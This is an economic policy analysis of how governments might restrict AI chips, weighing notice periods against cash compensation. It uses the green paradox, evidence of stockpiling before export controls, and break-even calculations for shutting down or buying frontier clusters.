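An idle hour on an AI chip is lost for good, and running the chip harder today takes little away from the work it can do next year. Customers use the H100 in Zeoli's example 70% of the time, so even constant use would increase its use by only about 43%. But an owner can change the order of the work, and a company that expects a ban on large training runs has a reason to train first and leave other work until later. It can also buy chips sooner than planned.

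### The green paradox

Economists have studied this behaviour most closely in fossil fuels. In 2008 the economist Hans-Werner Sinn argued that many climate policies make emissions worse, which he called the *green paradox*. Oil field owners can sell a barrel now or later. If a government announces future limits on oil use, the barrels they were keeping lose value, so they sell more now. The extra supply lowers today's price, and people burn more oil.

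Norman and Schlenker (2024), in *Empirical Tests of the Green Paradox for Climate Legislation*, set out a simple version in which oil costs nothing to extract and owners eventually sell all of it. Owners will spread their sales over many years only if the price rises at the rate of interest, because otherwise they would all prefer to sell earlier or later. Oil use then follows this path:

oil used in year t = r × η × S × e^(−r × η × t)

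S is the total stock of oil and r is the interest rate. The *price elasticity*, η, is the percentage by which use falls when the price rises by 1%. With r at 3% and η at 0.59, people use about 1.8% of the remaining oil each year.

Suppose a government announces that from the fortieth year it will cap oil use at 17% of its starting level. Without the cap, use would take a century to fall that far. Owners then have to sell about 14% of the original stock in other years, and oil use jumps by about a fifth on the day of the announcement.

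In this model the cap changes when people burn oil but not how much they burn in total. In practice, fuel becomes more expensive to extract as the easiest deposits run out, so owners also decide how much to leave in the ground. *Green Expectations* (Lemoine, 2013) shows that a future carbon price can then raise emissions before it starts and still lower total emissions.

### Tests in coal and oil markets

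In *Should we be Worried about the Green Paradox?*, Di Maria, Lange and van der Werf (2012) ran what they believe was the first test with real data. They studied the Acid Rain Program, an American law that capped sulfur dioxide emissions from power plants. It became law on 15 November 1990, and its first phase began on 1 January 1995 with 263 of the dirtier generating units. Mine owners therefore had four years' notice that coal, especially high-sulfur coal, would become harder to sell.

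The researchers used monthly records of coal deliveries from 1986 to 1994 to test for changes in the amount and quality of coal. They compared plants in the first phase with plants that already had to meet stricter sulfur rules.

| Prediction | What happened after the announcement |
|---|---|
| Coal becomes cheaper | Spot prices were about 9% lower in 1990–1992 than in 1987–1989 |
| Plants burn more coal | No overall increase, but plants that bought over 40% of their coal on the spot market raised their purchases by roughly 14% to 17% relative to other first-phase plants |
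| Plants switch to dirtier coal | No, first-phase plants bought cleaner coal on the spot market |

Most plants could not take advantage of the lower price because their coal contracts lasted about ten years on average. The price result is also weaker than it looks because it has no comparison group and the fall was only about 3% to 7% when measured against 1989 alone. But Bush had already proposed the cap that summer, so 1989 prices may include some of the effect.

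Lemoine studied the Waxman-Markey bill, which would have capped American greenhouse gas emissions from 2013. The House of Representatives passed it in 2009, but the Senate's version collapsed in April 2010, when Senator Lindsey Graham withdrew his support the weekend before its planned unveiling. If the prospect of a cap had made owners sell coal early, the bill's collapse should have led them to hold coal back, raising the price. Lemoine found that the price rose by $1.30 per short ton. He calculated that the expected law had acted like a subsidy of at least $0.60 per ton of carbon dioxide from coal.

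The published version of *Green expectations* attributes the price rise to companies storing more coal. It estimates that the legislative process may have added over 12 million tons of carbon dioxide by April 2010, a little more than two years' emissions from a 1,000-megawatt lignite plant. The bill failed, so no carbon cap later offset these emissions. A government that discusses a limit for years and then drops it may therefore do more harm than one that never raises the subject.

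Norman and Schlenker doubt that one weekend provides conclusive evidence. The Deepwater Horizon oil spill was unfolding that week, and the betting odds of the bill passing fell by ten percentage points over the weekend but regained almost five on Monday. They instead compared daily oil prices with these odds over a year and a half. They estimate that passing the bill would have raised world oil use at the time by 2% to 4%, and that the debate alone added one to three days' worth of world consumption. Because the bill never passed, they had to infer the first effect from prices.

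Lemoine had avoided betting odds because few people trade in those markets and the bettors may be watching energy prices themselves. Norman and Schlenker answer that the link was stronger on days when the odds moved sharply, usually because of committee meetings that Congress had scheduled well in advance. They also found that oil prices fell on news of the Dutch court's ruling for Urgenda, the group whose case later led the Netherlands to close the Hemweg plant.

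Together, these studies give good evidence that prices respond to expected limits. The evidence that people burn much more fuel is weaker, and the Acid Rain study shows how existing contracts can prevent such an increase.

### Chinese purchases before American export controls

The closest evidence for chips comes from Chinese companies that expected the United States to stop them from buying more. On 24 October 2023, Nvidia said new export rules applied immediately to five of its products, including two it had designed for China to comply with earlier rules. Fortune (2023) reported that Alibaba, ByteDance, Baidu and other Chinese companies had already placed orders for 2024 worth more than $5 billion. With no notice period, the companies had no time to bring those deliveries forward.

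Nvidia then designed a weaker chip for China, the H20, and began selling it in the first half of 2024. Analysts cited by Fortune (2025) estimate that it shipped about 1 million H20s that year, for around $12 billion. Liu reported in *Nvidia Faces Dilemma After Chinese Firms Rush to Order $16 Billion* that Chinese companies ordered at least another $16 billion worth in the first three months of 2025. At the 2024 average price, that would buy about 1.3 million chips, a third more than Nvidia shipped in all of 2024.

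KrASIA's *ByteDance, Alibaba, and Tencent stockpile billions worth of Nvidia chips* reports that the three companies began preparing for a ban in 2024. They asked Nvidia to deliver about 1 million H20s, roughly a year's supply, ideally by the end of May 2025. When the US government began requiring a licence for the chip in April, Nvidia had delivered only several billion dollars' worth of more than $12 billion in rush orders. An executive at a leading Chinese technology company said the whole industry had expected the restriction and every major company had been stockpiling.

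The companies feared a ban, but The Standard links the surge partly to demand for the cheap AI models of DeepSeek, a Chinese start-up. Nobody has measured how much each cause contributed. Higher demand explains why the companies wanted more chips, but their request for a year's supply within months looks more like a response to an expected deadline.

The stockpile also provided less computing power than the same number of H100s would. KrASIA puts the H20 at about a tenth of an H100's computing power for training and a fifth for inference. A million H20s would therefore equal 100,000 to 200,000 H100s, or about 1% of the AI computing power running worldwide at the end of 2025.

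An export ban encourages stockpiling more than a closure rule would, because it stops deliveries but lets buyers keep using the chips they already have. Under a closure rule, even a chip bought the day before the deadline has to be shut down with the rest. But if owners expect cash compensation, or expect to keep running their chips in a monitored facility, they have much the same reason to stockpile as the Chinese companies did.

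### Kaplow's case against relief

Kaplow's main objection to notice and compensation concerns what owners do before any announcement. In *An Economic Analysis of Legal Transitions* (1986), he argued that uncertainty about government is in many ways like any other business risk, and that markets usually handle such risks better than government relief does. An investor who expects relief has less reason to consider whether a future government might restrict what he is building.

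Suppose the workshop's owner is considering a new machine that costs $400,000 and would earn $100,000 a year for five years. He thinks there is a 40% chance that the city will announce a ban after the first year.

| If a ban comes, the owner expects | Average earnings | Does he buy? |
|---|---|---|
| No relief | $340,000 | No |
| Two years' notice | $420,000 | Yes |
| Cash for all lost earnings | $500,000 | Yes |

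Notice periods and cash compensation both lead an owner to buy a machine that he would otherwise have thought too risky. For hazardous products, Kaplow ranks delay below cash. He also ranks it below grandfathering, which exempts existing assets from the new rule, because a delay can let new investors escape the rule for a while too. They may rush to buy before the deadline.

If a government must give relief, Kaplow would often prefer a milder rule now to the full rule later, because the strictest part of a rule usually adds the least benefit. For chips, this favours stopping the largest training runs immediately and letting other work continue.

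Owners reply that it is unfair to change the law after they have relied on it. Kaplow calls this circular, since people can reasonably expect relief only if governments normally give it. He is more concerned that a government will single out a few owners. This could matter for AI because relatively few facilities hold most of the chips. But he points out that large companies with many shareholders can absorb losses that would ruin an individual. That makes relief less important for Microsoft than for a small start-up.

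Compensation can also win political support. Germany's payment to RWE came with the company's promise not to challenge the compensation. Kaplow answers that payments can just as easily win support for bad rules, and that politicians may pay only the losers with influence. These are good reasons to watch who gets paid. But if owners can block a closure until someone pays them, refusing to pay may keep the dangerous asset running.

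The objection about trust is harder to answer. Investors may not believe a government that seizes property once and promises never to do it again, and if they don't, they will stay away. Kaplow answers that the fear of losing dangerous assets usefully discourages people from building them, while the fear of losing any asset discourages all investment. AI chips are hard to place in either group, because the same chip can train a dangerous model or answer customers' questions. Restricting only the dangerous use would damage trust less than taking the chips.

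Kaplow's argument applies more strongly to chips than to coal plants. All five Dutch coal plants already existed when the ban became law, so refusing compensation could no longer change the decision to build them. If chip sales keep growing at their recent pace, about 60% of the computing power owners hold a year from now will come from chips that nobody has bought yet. Terms a government announces today can still affect most of those purchases.

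### Cut-off dates, transfer bans and registration

Whether notice attracts new buyers depends on how quickly a chip pays for itself. The table uses Zeoli's $40,000 H100 and assumes that someone buys it on the day of the announcement, must shut it down permanently at the deadline, and can't resell it after that.

| Notice period | Income by the deadline | Gain or loss for the buyer |
|---|---|---|
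| 120 days | $10,700 | −$29,300 |
| 1 year | $32,500 | −$7,500 |
| 2 years | $50,300 | +$10,300 |

Short notice is enough to discourage purchases, while two years' notice makes them profitable. A promise of cash can remove this deterrent. If the government paid a chip's full remaining value after 120 days, a buyer who had paid $40,000 for the chip would receive about $90,000.

A *cut-off date* removes the incentive to buy chips just to get a notice period or cash, because chips bought after that date qualify for neither. Their owners would have to put them straight into a monitored facility or leave them switched off. If the cut-off is the day of the announcement, companies that see the rule coming will buy chips beforehand, as the Chinese companies did, so the date has to be earlier. A legislature could use the day the rule was formally proposed.

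The law must also define when a chip counts as bought. If the order date counts, companies can place large orders and cancel them later. If the delivery date counts, a company that signed a binding contract a year earlier loses out because its supplier was slow. One compromise is to reimburse buyers for non-refundable deposits they paid before the cut-off date, without giving the undelivered chips a notice period.

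Stricter rules for new assets can also keep old ones in use for longer. Di Maria and colleagues describe how American sulfur rules in the 1970s were stricter for new power plants, so owners extended the lives of their old boilers. A cut-off date could similarly make older chips more valuable, but only until the common deadline.

A transfer ban removes the incentive to sell or move chips to places where the rule does not apply. It needs an exception for moves to monitored facilities, since consolidation depends on such moves. It also has to cover remote use, because an owner could keep his chips at home and rent them to a customer abroad. Chinese companies responded to export controls by looking for ways to use Nvidia chips outside China. An owner who needs money quickly would suffer most from the ban, so the government might offer to buy chips at a fixed price.

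Requiring owners to register their chips on the first day makes hiding chips less attractive if only registered chips qualify for notice and cash. An owner who leaves a chip off the list gives up its lawful income during the notice period and any later payment. The other two rules also depend on registration, because without a list an inspector cannot easily tell whether a chip arrived after the cut-off date or has left the country. Owners can declare their chips on the first day even if inspectors need months to check them.

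Registration is much less effective if a government itself wants to hide chips, which is the risk that Scher and colleagues see in a staged schedule. Other countries would then need their own ways to check the lists. The three rules also don't stop an owner from bringing large training runs forward. Preventing that would require an immediate halt to such runs.

### Whether recent buyers could have foreseen limits

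A government also has to decide what it owes people who bought chips before the cut-off date. The Dutch court counted warnings from before Uniper's investment against the company, and Scher and colleagues list several warnings that chip buyers had. In 2015 Sam Altman, now the head of OpenAI, called superintelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has put the chance of a civilization-scale catastrophe at 10% to 25%. In 2023 hundreds of prominent people signed a statement that compared the risk of extinction from AI to the risks of pandemics and nuclear war.

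These warnings about AI were less specific than the ones Uniper received. Dutch ministers had talked about coal plants, named the equipment that owners might have to install and given a rough date. The AI warnings described a danger, but the buyer of an H100 could not have learned from them that he might have to move it within 120 days. Scher and colleagues proposed that deadline in November 2025, but wrote in the same paper that the political will for such an agreement did not yet exist. A buyer who read the paper could reasonably conclude that the rule was possible but unlikely.

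About 60% of the computing power ever sold is less than a year old, so its owners bought it well after the warnings of 2015 and 2023. Under the Dutch approach to half-expected losses, they might have to bear only part of the loss. AI companies would have the weakest claim, particularly against a limit on training, because some of the clearest warnings came from their own leaders. A university, or a company that rents out chips only for inference, could more credibly say it did not expect to lose the use of its chips.

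Even a buyer who foresaw a limit might have bought anyway. An H100 bought in late 2023 had paid for itself by about spring 2025, so the risk of a closure several years away gave buyers little reason to hold back.

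## When paying cash is cheaper than waiting

To choose between giving a chip owner more notice and paying them cash, officials have to estimate how much of the chip's remaining value the owner would recover in another month, and how much harm to expect in that month.

### How much value a notice period returns

Suppose an asset's earnings fall by a fixed percentage each year. Seen from today, each year's earnings are then worth a constant fraction of the previous year's. Call that fraction k:

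k = (1 − yearly fall in earnings) ÷ (1 + discount rate)

The remaining value is the present value of the first year's earnings multiplied by 1 + k + k² and so on, with one term for each year the asset has left. A notice period returns the first few terms of the same sum. Dividing the shorter sum by the longer one gives:

share returned = (1 − k^n) ÷ (1 − k^L)

Here n is the notice period in years and L is the number of earning years left. The solvent workshop's machine would earn the same amount each year for five years. At a 5% discount rate, two years' notice lets the workshop recover 43% of the machine's remaining value.

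The next table applies the formula at an 8% discount rate to a power plant with level earnings and to a chip whose earnings fall 35% a year.

| | Power plant | AI chip |
|---|---|---|
| Earning years left | 25 | 4 |
| k | 0.93 | 0.60 |
| Returned by one month's notice | 0.7% | 4.8% |
| Returned by 120 days | 3% | 18% |
| Returned by one year | 9% | 46% |
| Returned by two years | 17% | 73% |
| Returned by ten years | 63% | Everything |

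The plant would need about six and a half years' notice to recover the share of its value that the chip recovers in one year. Three of the Dutch coal plants received ten years' notice. For this plant, that would recover the same share of value as 19 months' notice would for the chip.

The 35% figure is close to what falling GPU prices imply. *To Store or To Regenerate?* (2026), which compares the cost of storing AI-generated content with the cost of making it again, estimates that the price of a given amount of data-centre GPU performance falls about 30% a year. In an ordinary market, old chips compete with new ones, so their rents should fall at a similar pace. Earnings after running costs fall somewhat faster. For an H100 rented at $2.35 an hour, a 30% cut in rent lowers them by about 36%.

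Other evidence gives other rates. The table keeps the four-year life and the 8% discount rate.

| Basis for the rate | Yearly fall in earnings | Returned by 120 days | By one year | By two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level earnings, for comparison | 0% | 9% | 28% | 54% |
| Rents fall 18% a year, as the A100's did | 22% | 14% | 38% | 66% |
| Resale price of the A100 | 27% | 15% | 41% | 69% |
| Price of new GPU performance | 35% | 18% | 46% | 73% |
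| Resale price of the V100 | 48% | 23% | 55% | 81% |

The two resale rates come from prices *DumpsterCluster* collected, and they probably overstate the fall in yearly earnings. A used chip gets cheaper partly because it has fewer years left, even if it earns as much each year as before. These prices also fall by a larger percentage each year as a chip ages, so a single rate may be too high for a new chip and too low for an old one.

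A longer remaining life changes the result only slightly. If the chip in the 35% case had six years left instead of four, one year's notice would return 42% of its value instead of 46%, because the chip earns little in the extra years. As long as rents fall, a year's notice therefore returns between a third and a little over half of a typical chip's value.

### The break-even rule

Suppose the government pays owners for everything they have not recovered by the deadline. The cost of choosing a particular deadline is then:

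total cost = payment for the stranded value + expected harm before the deadline

Moving the deadline back a month lowers the payment by what the asset earns in that month, and raises the expected harm by that month's security cost. The government should keep extending notice as long as:

one month's earnings > extra chance of a disaster in that month × loss from the disaster

The workshop's machine earns about $8,300 a month, so the city does better to pay the owner to stop if the fumes cause $10,000 of harm a month, but to let the machine run if they cause $5,000. The city can measure the harm from fumes, but a government has to estimate both the chance of an AI disaster and the loss it would cause.

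The rule should include only how much a closure would reduce the chance of harm, which is close to zero if a foreign company would train the same dangerous model anyway.

The rule also assumes full compensation. A government that pays half the stranded value saves only half as much by waiting, so it should shut the chips down sooner. If it pays nothing, waiting saves it nothing, and a treasury that considered only its own budget would never give notice. The owner would then bear the whole loss, which is one reason to count everyone's costs, not just the treasury's.

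### How small a chance reverses the answer

Nvidia's accounts provide the best-documented value for the world's AI chips. According to Epoch AI's record of those accounts, the company sold $309 billion of data-centre equipment between February 2022 and October 2025. It sold another $334 billion of equipment in the following year. In late October 2026, equipment bought in the previous two years still had about $386 billion of value left. This estimate is based on what the chips cost rather than on 2026 rents, and it excludes other makers' chips and $142 billion of older Nvidia equipment.

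At 4.8%, the first month of notice returns about $18 billion of the $386 billion. Earnings then fall about 3.5% each month, to $8 billion in the twenty-fourth month. Dividing each month's earnings by the size of a possible loss gives the chance of disaster at which waiting stops being worthwhile.

| Loss from the disaster | Break-even chance in the first month | Break-even chance in the 24th month |
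|---|---|---|
| $1 trillion | 1 in 54 | 1 in 124 |
| $10 trillion | 1 in 540 | 1 in 1,240 |
| $100 trillion | 1 in 5,400 | 1 in 12,400 |
| Everyone's death, at $10 million a life | 1 in 4.3 million | 1 in 9.9 million |

These are thresholds, and nobody has measured the actual chance. The amount in the third row is roughly a year of the world's economic output, since Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts $1 trillion at almost 1% of it. The $10 million in the last row is the value American regulators generally place on preventing one death, according to Stanford GSB (2026).

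Scher and colleagues write that many people think there is around a 10% chance of future AI causing human extinction. If, purely for illustration, this chance were spread evenly over ten years, it would come to about 1 in 1,200 a month. Even if the disaster cost only $100 trillion, the security cost would be $83 billion a month, more than four times what the first month saves. Waiting would be cheaper only if the chips covered by the closure caused less than about a fifth of the monthly risk.

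Someone who puts the ten-year chance of disaster at 1%, again as an illustration, would calculate a security cost of $8 billion a month. On the same assumptions, they would let the chips run for almost two years. Two people who agree on the value of the chips and the cost of a disaster can still choose opposite policies if one thinks the disaster is ten times as likely.

The size of the assumed loss matters just as much. The economist Charles Jones, quoted by Stanford GSB, says that even a 1% probability of extinction would justify economically large action. If a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1% chance of one person's death is worth $100,000, and extinction would kill about eight billion people. With a loss of that size, the person who estimates 1% should also stop the chips immediately.

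At that point the rule gives the same result whether the monthly chance is one in ten or one in a million, so the decision depends entirely on whether shutting down these chips reduces the chance at all. The $10 million figure also comes from decisions about small risks to individuals, and economists can reasonably doubt that it applies to a risk to everyone at once. The rule is more informative for losses between $1 trillion and $100 trillion, such as a cyberattack that disables essential services in many countries, because moderate changes in the estimates can alter the result.

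The calculation is less sensitive to the value of the chips. If they are worth $1 trillion instead of $386 billion, the first month's saving rises to $48 billion, and the break-even chance of a $10 trillion loss rises from 1 in 540 to 1 in 210. People's estimates of the danger differ by far more than that.

An asset can also become more dangerous while its earnings shrink. The next table applies the rule month by month for three illustrative starting levels of security cost. A cost of $2 billion, for example, is the expected loss from a 1 in 5,000 chance of losing $10 trillion.

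| Security cost in the first month | Notice if the cost stays the same | Notice if it doubles every four months |
|---|---|---|
| $2 billion | 48 months, the chips' whole life | 11 months |
| $4 billion | 43 months | 8 months |
| $8 billion | 24 months | 4 months |
| $20 billion | None | None |

In the last column, harm grows at the same rate as AI's task lengths have, although it may grow faster or slower. At that rate, a government that is unsure whether the starting cost is $2 billion or $8 billion is choosing between four and eleven months. If harm stays constant, it is choosing between two years and four.

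This month-by-month rule can go wrong when inspectors need time to start work. If they need three months, those months may be the most dangerous and the later ones fairly safe. Under the rule, the government would stop the chips on the first day and never consider what happens afterwards. It might be better to switch them off for three months and then let them run under inspection.

### What a payment really costs

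A payment of $18 billion transfers money from taxpayers to chip owners, so the country as a whole loses only the work that the chips no longer do. The notes to the treaty in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* similarly describe the cost of a ban on making new AI chips as the value those chips could have produced in permitted uses.

If the chips are off, the real loss of computing roughly equals the payment, because the chips' monthly earnings are what customers pay for computing minus what it costs to provide. An estimate that adds the $18 billion payment to $18 billion of lost computing therefore counts the same loss twice. That would double the break-even chance of a $10 trillion loss, from 1 in 540 to about 1 in 270, and make waiting look much better than it is.

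A shutdown also has costs beyond the payment itself. Many customers value computing at more than they pay for it, and they lose that difference. Governments also have to raise the money, and taxes discourage some work and investment. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that favours lower taxes, estimates this extra cost at 14 to 52 cents per dollar of federal revenue, averaging about 44 cents. Other economists' estimates go as low as 6 cents. Using Cato's average, an $18 billion payment would cost the country another $8 billion, bringing the cost of a full shutdown to at least $26 billion in its first month. These added costs are a reason to wait slightly longer than the simple rule suggests.

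Buying the chips costs the country much less if they keep working. Suppose the government buys a cluster of 100,000 H100s at the example chip's remaining value of $36,000 each, or $3.6 billion in total. It then leases the cluster out for monitored inference and recovers an illustrative 70% of the price. The country loses the $1.1 billion of value that training would have added, plus about $0.5 billion from raising taxes to cover the gap between the purchase price and the amount recovered. The total cost is $1.6 billion, less than half the purchase price, so counting the full $3.6 billion as a cost would bias the comparison strongly towards waiting.

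A notice period that bars new competitors also transfers money, though no payment appears in the budget. Existing chip owners can charge more, and their customers pay the compensation through higher rents. In a George Washington University paper on the cost of taxation, Mannix discusses a similar transfer, an American rule on renewable fuels that in effect taxes petrol to subsidize ethanol. He argues that transfers by regulation are unlikely to be as efficient as the tax system, so the usual cost of taxation may be a lower bound on their cost.

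Kaplow argues that governments should generally treat gains and losses from a new rule alike, which suggests that companies that gain could help compensate those that lose. A halt to chip production would make surviving chips scarcer. If a training limit closed one company's cluster while another company's older inference chips rose in value, a levy on the second company's gain could help pay the first. The levy would be hard to set because chip rents also rise for other reasons, but people who own no chips would pay less of the compensation.

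Ownership of the assets also matters to a country acting alone. If it pays a foreign company, the money leaves the country, so its taxpayers would count the whole payment as a loss. In an agreement between several countries, one country's loss would be another's gain, and they could share the cost.

### Where the danger and the money are

So far the calculation has treated the world's chips as a single group, but the newest clusters probably account for most of the danger from training. They also account for most of the value, with equipment from the last twelve months making up $286 billion of the $386 billion in the estimate based on Nvidia's sales.

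New clusters are expensive mainly because they are large. *To Store or To Regenerate?* prices Nvidia's B200 at $40,000. The chip performs 2,250 trillion 16-bit operations a second, more than twice as many as an H100, so it costs about $17,600 per H100-equivalent. Epoch AI estimates that the H100 and H200 sold for about $25,600 on average in 2025. A government would therefore pay less for each unit of computing power in a new cluster but would have to buy many more units.

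Epoch AI's best guess is that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together had fewer than 4 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, or about 20% to 30% of those in operation. With the AI labs inside Google and Meta included, the share was probably still below half. At the B200's price, 4 million H100-equivalents would cost $70 billion. If the three companies' computing power has tripled since the end of 2025, it would cost about $210 billion.

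This concentration can reverse the rule's result. As an illustration, a 1 in 1,000 chance each month of a $10 trillion loss gives a security cost of $10 billion. If the chips are treated as one block that earns $18 billion, the government should wait. But if the frontier clusters earn 30% of the income and cause 90% of the danger, they earn $5.4 billion and carry a security cost of $9 billion, so the government should pay cash to retire them now.

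| Chips | Earnings in the first month | Security cost | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier clusters | $5.5 billion | $9 billion | Pay and stop |
| All other chips | $13 billion | $1 billion | Give notice |

If the frontier clusters earned 60% of the income, their first month would be worth $11 billion and the government should let them run too. The decision depends on whether the danger is more concentrated in these clusters than the income is. That seems likely for training, because small clusters take so long to finish a large run. It is less clear for the misuse of existing models, which can run on far fewer chips.

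Waiting could make it more expensive to buy only the frontier clusters. In an example from Epoch AI, the two leading companies start with a fifth of the world's computing power, expand by a third more than everyone else each year, and double their share in two and a half years. If that happened, a government that waited would have to buy a larger share of the world's computing power, and the total would have grown too.

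### What fast depreciation does to the bill

Fast depreciation makes waiting attractive because the amount left to compensate falls substantially each month. A year of notice would reduce $386 billion of stranded value to about $209 billion in today's money, and two years would reduce it to about $103 billion.

Fast depreciation also makes the initial compensation small relative to the owner's earnings. If the plant and the chips from the first table each earn $100 million in the next year, the plant has a remaining value of $1.07 billion and the chips only $202 million. A government could therefore shut down the chips immediately for about two years of their present earnings, compared with almost eleven years for the plant. Governments closing coal plants had a strong financial reason to give notice instead of cash. That reason is weaker for chips, even though they lose value faster during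 a notice period.

The case for a shrinking bill also assumes that nobody buys more equipment. Existing equipment would lose about $53 billion of value in the first quarter of notice, but Nvidia's customers bought about twice that much new data-centre equipment, $107.6 billion, in the quarter to October 2026. Without a cut-off date, each quarter of waiting could raise the bill. Nvidia evidently expects sales to continue, since its commitments to its own suppliers grew from $279 billion to $390 billion in three months (Tom's Hardware, *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*, 2026).

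Rising rents can undo the saving too. Epoch AI estimates that rents rose by about 30% in early 2026, so a government that had waited to pay less would have paid more. A government can avoid this by fixing the price of each chip on the day of the announcement and reducing it every month by a published percentage, but it then takes the risk that rents fall instead.

### Mixed schemes for chips

Instead of a full closure now or later, a government can impose a milder rule now. Kaplow often prefers this option, reasoning that applying 90% of a well-designed rule immediately sacrifices far less than 10% of its benefit, while a delay that gives owners the same relief sacrifices about 10%.

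The next table compares four ways of acting partly now. The payments are for the four-year chip whose earnings fall 35% a year, except in the first row, which uses the earlier estimate of how a training ban might affect an H100's value.

| Scheme | Payment per $100 of remaining value | What keeps running |
|---|---|---|
| Stop large training, allow monitored inference | From nothing to about $42 | Existing models |
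| Pay rent for powered-off chips | $4.80 in the first month, $46 over a year | Nothing |
| Offer a falling price before an unpaid closure in a year | $46 at the start, $21 after six months | Chips whose owners have not sold |
| Buy the largest clusters, let small ones age out | $100 for large clusters, nothing for small ones | Small clusters |

There is little evidence on who would refuse these offers. Koopmanschap and Barten compare ways to verify an agreement but assess only technical feasibility, setting aside legal, commercial and sovereignty objections. We therefore have to infer who is likely to refuse from what each owner would gain or lose.

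#### Stopping large training at once

If most of the danger comes from large training runs, this scheme gives up less useful computing per dollar than the others. The government does not need to buy anything, and customers keep their services. Owners lose the difference between what their chips earned with training and what they earn without it. Part of that loss is a transfer to inference customers, who pay less because rents fall when AI companies stop renting clusters for training.

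Whether the government pays for the rest is mostly a question of fairness and politics. Paying the full $42 per $100 on all $386 billion of equipment would cost about $160 billion. The government could reduce this sharply by paying only companies that rent out chips and leaving out the AI companies that knew most about the risk.

Existing models and hidden training runs remain dangerous. Scher and colleagues would also extend controls to inference once an AI system can do much of the work of AI research, and those controls would require more intrusive monitoring. The scheme is therefore more worthwhile while existing models still need a lot of human help with research.

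AI companies would be most likely to refuse, since each depends on having a better model next year. They may object less if their competitors have to stop too. A cloud provider with long contracts has less at stake, but could resist inspectors who want to see its customers' work.

#### Paying rent for powered-off chips

Germany's lignite reserve paid owners for idle plants, and a government could do the same for chips that inspectors cannot yet check. The rent should equal what the chips would have earned, minus the costs owners save while the chips are idle. *Puro-2B* (2026), a paper on training a small language model cheaply, lists reference rental rates for mid-2026. The monthly figures below assume that customers would have used the chips 70% of the time.

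| Chip | Reference rate per hour | Income per month at 70% use |
|---|---|---|
| H200 | $4.00 | $2,040 |
| H100 | $3.25 | $1,660 |
| A100, 80 GB | $1.79 | $910 |

Switching off an H100 saves its owner around $75 a month in electricity, but the owner still pays for the building. At the reference rate, a fair rent would therefore be about $1,590 a month per H100, or $159 million a month for a cluster of 100,000.

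Owners of frontier clusters would ask for more. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year for xAI's Colossus 1 data centre, which has about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of Colossus 2. That is at most $4,200 a month per H100-equivalent, counting only Colossus 1's capacity. Epoch AI suspects that Anthropic is paying a large premium. If a law promised "market rent" without naming a rate, every owner would have reason to cite this contract.

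The rent also has to fall over time. If the government kept paying the first month's rate for four years, it would pay about twice the chip's remaining value. Even if the rent fell by the right amount, two years of payments would cost 73% of the value, and the owner would keep the chips. A government that is unsure how long the shutdown will last could ask for the right to deduct past rent from a later purchase price.

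While the chips are off, they cannot train anything or serve dangerous models. But the owner can restart them within hours, so the safety lasts only as long as inspectors can keep watch. The quick restart is also the scheme's advantage if better monitoring arrives in a year, because the owner can then use the chips again.

Companies that sell their own AI services might refuse even a generous rent, because customers who leave during the shutdown may not return. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) calculates that a one-year delay costs an American AI facility more than doubling electricity prices would. By the same arithmetic, even free electricity would not make up for a lost year, so cheap power cannot replace the rent.

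#### Offering a price that falls each month

Germany lowered its maximum payment to hard-coal owners from one auction to the next, and plants still open at the end faced closure without compensation. A similar offer for chips has to fall quickly enough that owners do better by selling now than by waiting. If the price fell each month only by what the chip earned that month, owners would be equally well off whenever they sold, and might as well keep training.

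With an unpaid closure in one year, the least an owner should accept is what he could still earn by then:

| Time since the announcement | Lowest acceptable price per $100 of original remaining value |
|---|---|
| At the start | $46 |
| 3 months | $33 |
| 6 months | $21 |
| 9 months | $10 |
| 12 months | $0 |

The government would need to offer a little more than $46 at the start and then lower its offer faster than the figures in the table fall. If every owner accepted at once, it would pay about $177 billion for equipment with a remaining value of $386 billion. Owners would bear the rest of the loss. The low price works only if they believe the government will otherwise shut down the chips without paying. An owner who expects parliament to postpone the deadline by a year will hold out for $73.

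The larger problem is which chips owners would sell first. An owner with old or idle equipment will gladly take $46, while a company halfway through a promising training run may refuse many times that, so the government could easily spend its first billions on the safest chips. Officials could divide each bid by the size of the cluster, as Germany divided each bid by the plant's emissions, so that a connected cluster of 100,000 chips ranks ahead of the same number scattered over a hundred sites.

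Even then, Scher and colleagues doubt that a voluntary scheme would be enough for an international agreement. Some owners would always refuse, and the United States and China would each suspect the other of keeping chips back. A falling price is more useful for reducing the number of chips than for removing the last dangerous cluster.

#### Buying the largest clusters first

A government worried about the next frontier model could buy the few clusters capable of training it and leave everyone else alone. Each purchase would be large, since one moderate-to-large data centre now uses AI chips costing billions of dollars (Fortune, 2026).

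The price must also cover more than the chips. Epoch AI cites an estimate that a complete server with eight H100s, including its networking, sells for about 38% more than the eight chips alone. Epoch AI's chip-cost figures leave out servers, the wider cluster and the building. If officials set prices from those figures, they would not compensate owners for cooling systems left with no chips to cool. It may be cheaper to buy the whole site, or to buy only the right to run large training on it.

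Relatively few owners would have to agree. Tom's Hardware reports that the largest cloud companies accounted for more than half of Nvidia's data-centre sales last quarter. Negotiating with a handful of companies is quicker than finding thousands, but each would know that the scheme fails without it and could demand a high price, as RWE and LEAG could. Compulsory purchase would remove that bargaining power but start the legal dispute over what the chips are worth. Many clusters also have a tenant, such as OpenAI or Anthropic, that may have a claim of its own. Including clusters abroad would require the agreement of their host governments.

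The scheme leaves small clusters in place and relies on their chips aging. Shavell's case for letting existing assets continue fits a university with 64 H100s quite well, since moving the chips costs a lot compared with the danger they pose. The university may even give them up willingly. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests building public computing facilities that researchers can use cheaply, so they no longer need their own chips.

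But chips age out slowly, and better training methods would make the remaining ones more dangerous in the meantime. As Scher and colleagues point out, the danger also depends on the number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the world's total, so buying the largest clusters doesn't make the remaining chips less dangerous. Small clusters can safely age out only if research into better training methods also slows down, or if the government sets a date by which those still running must be monitored.
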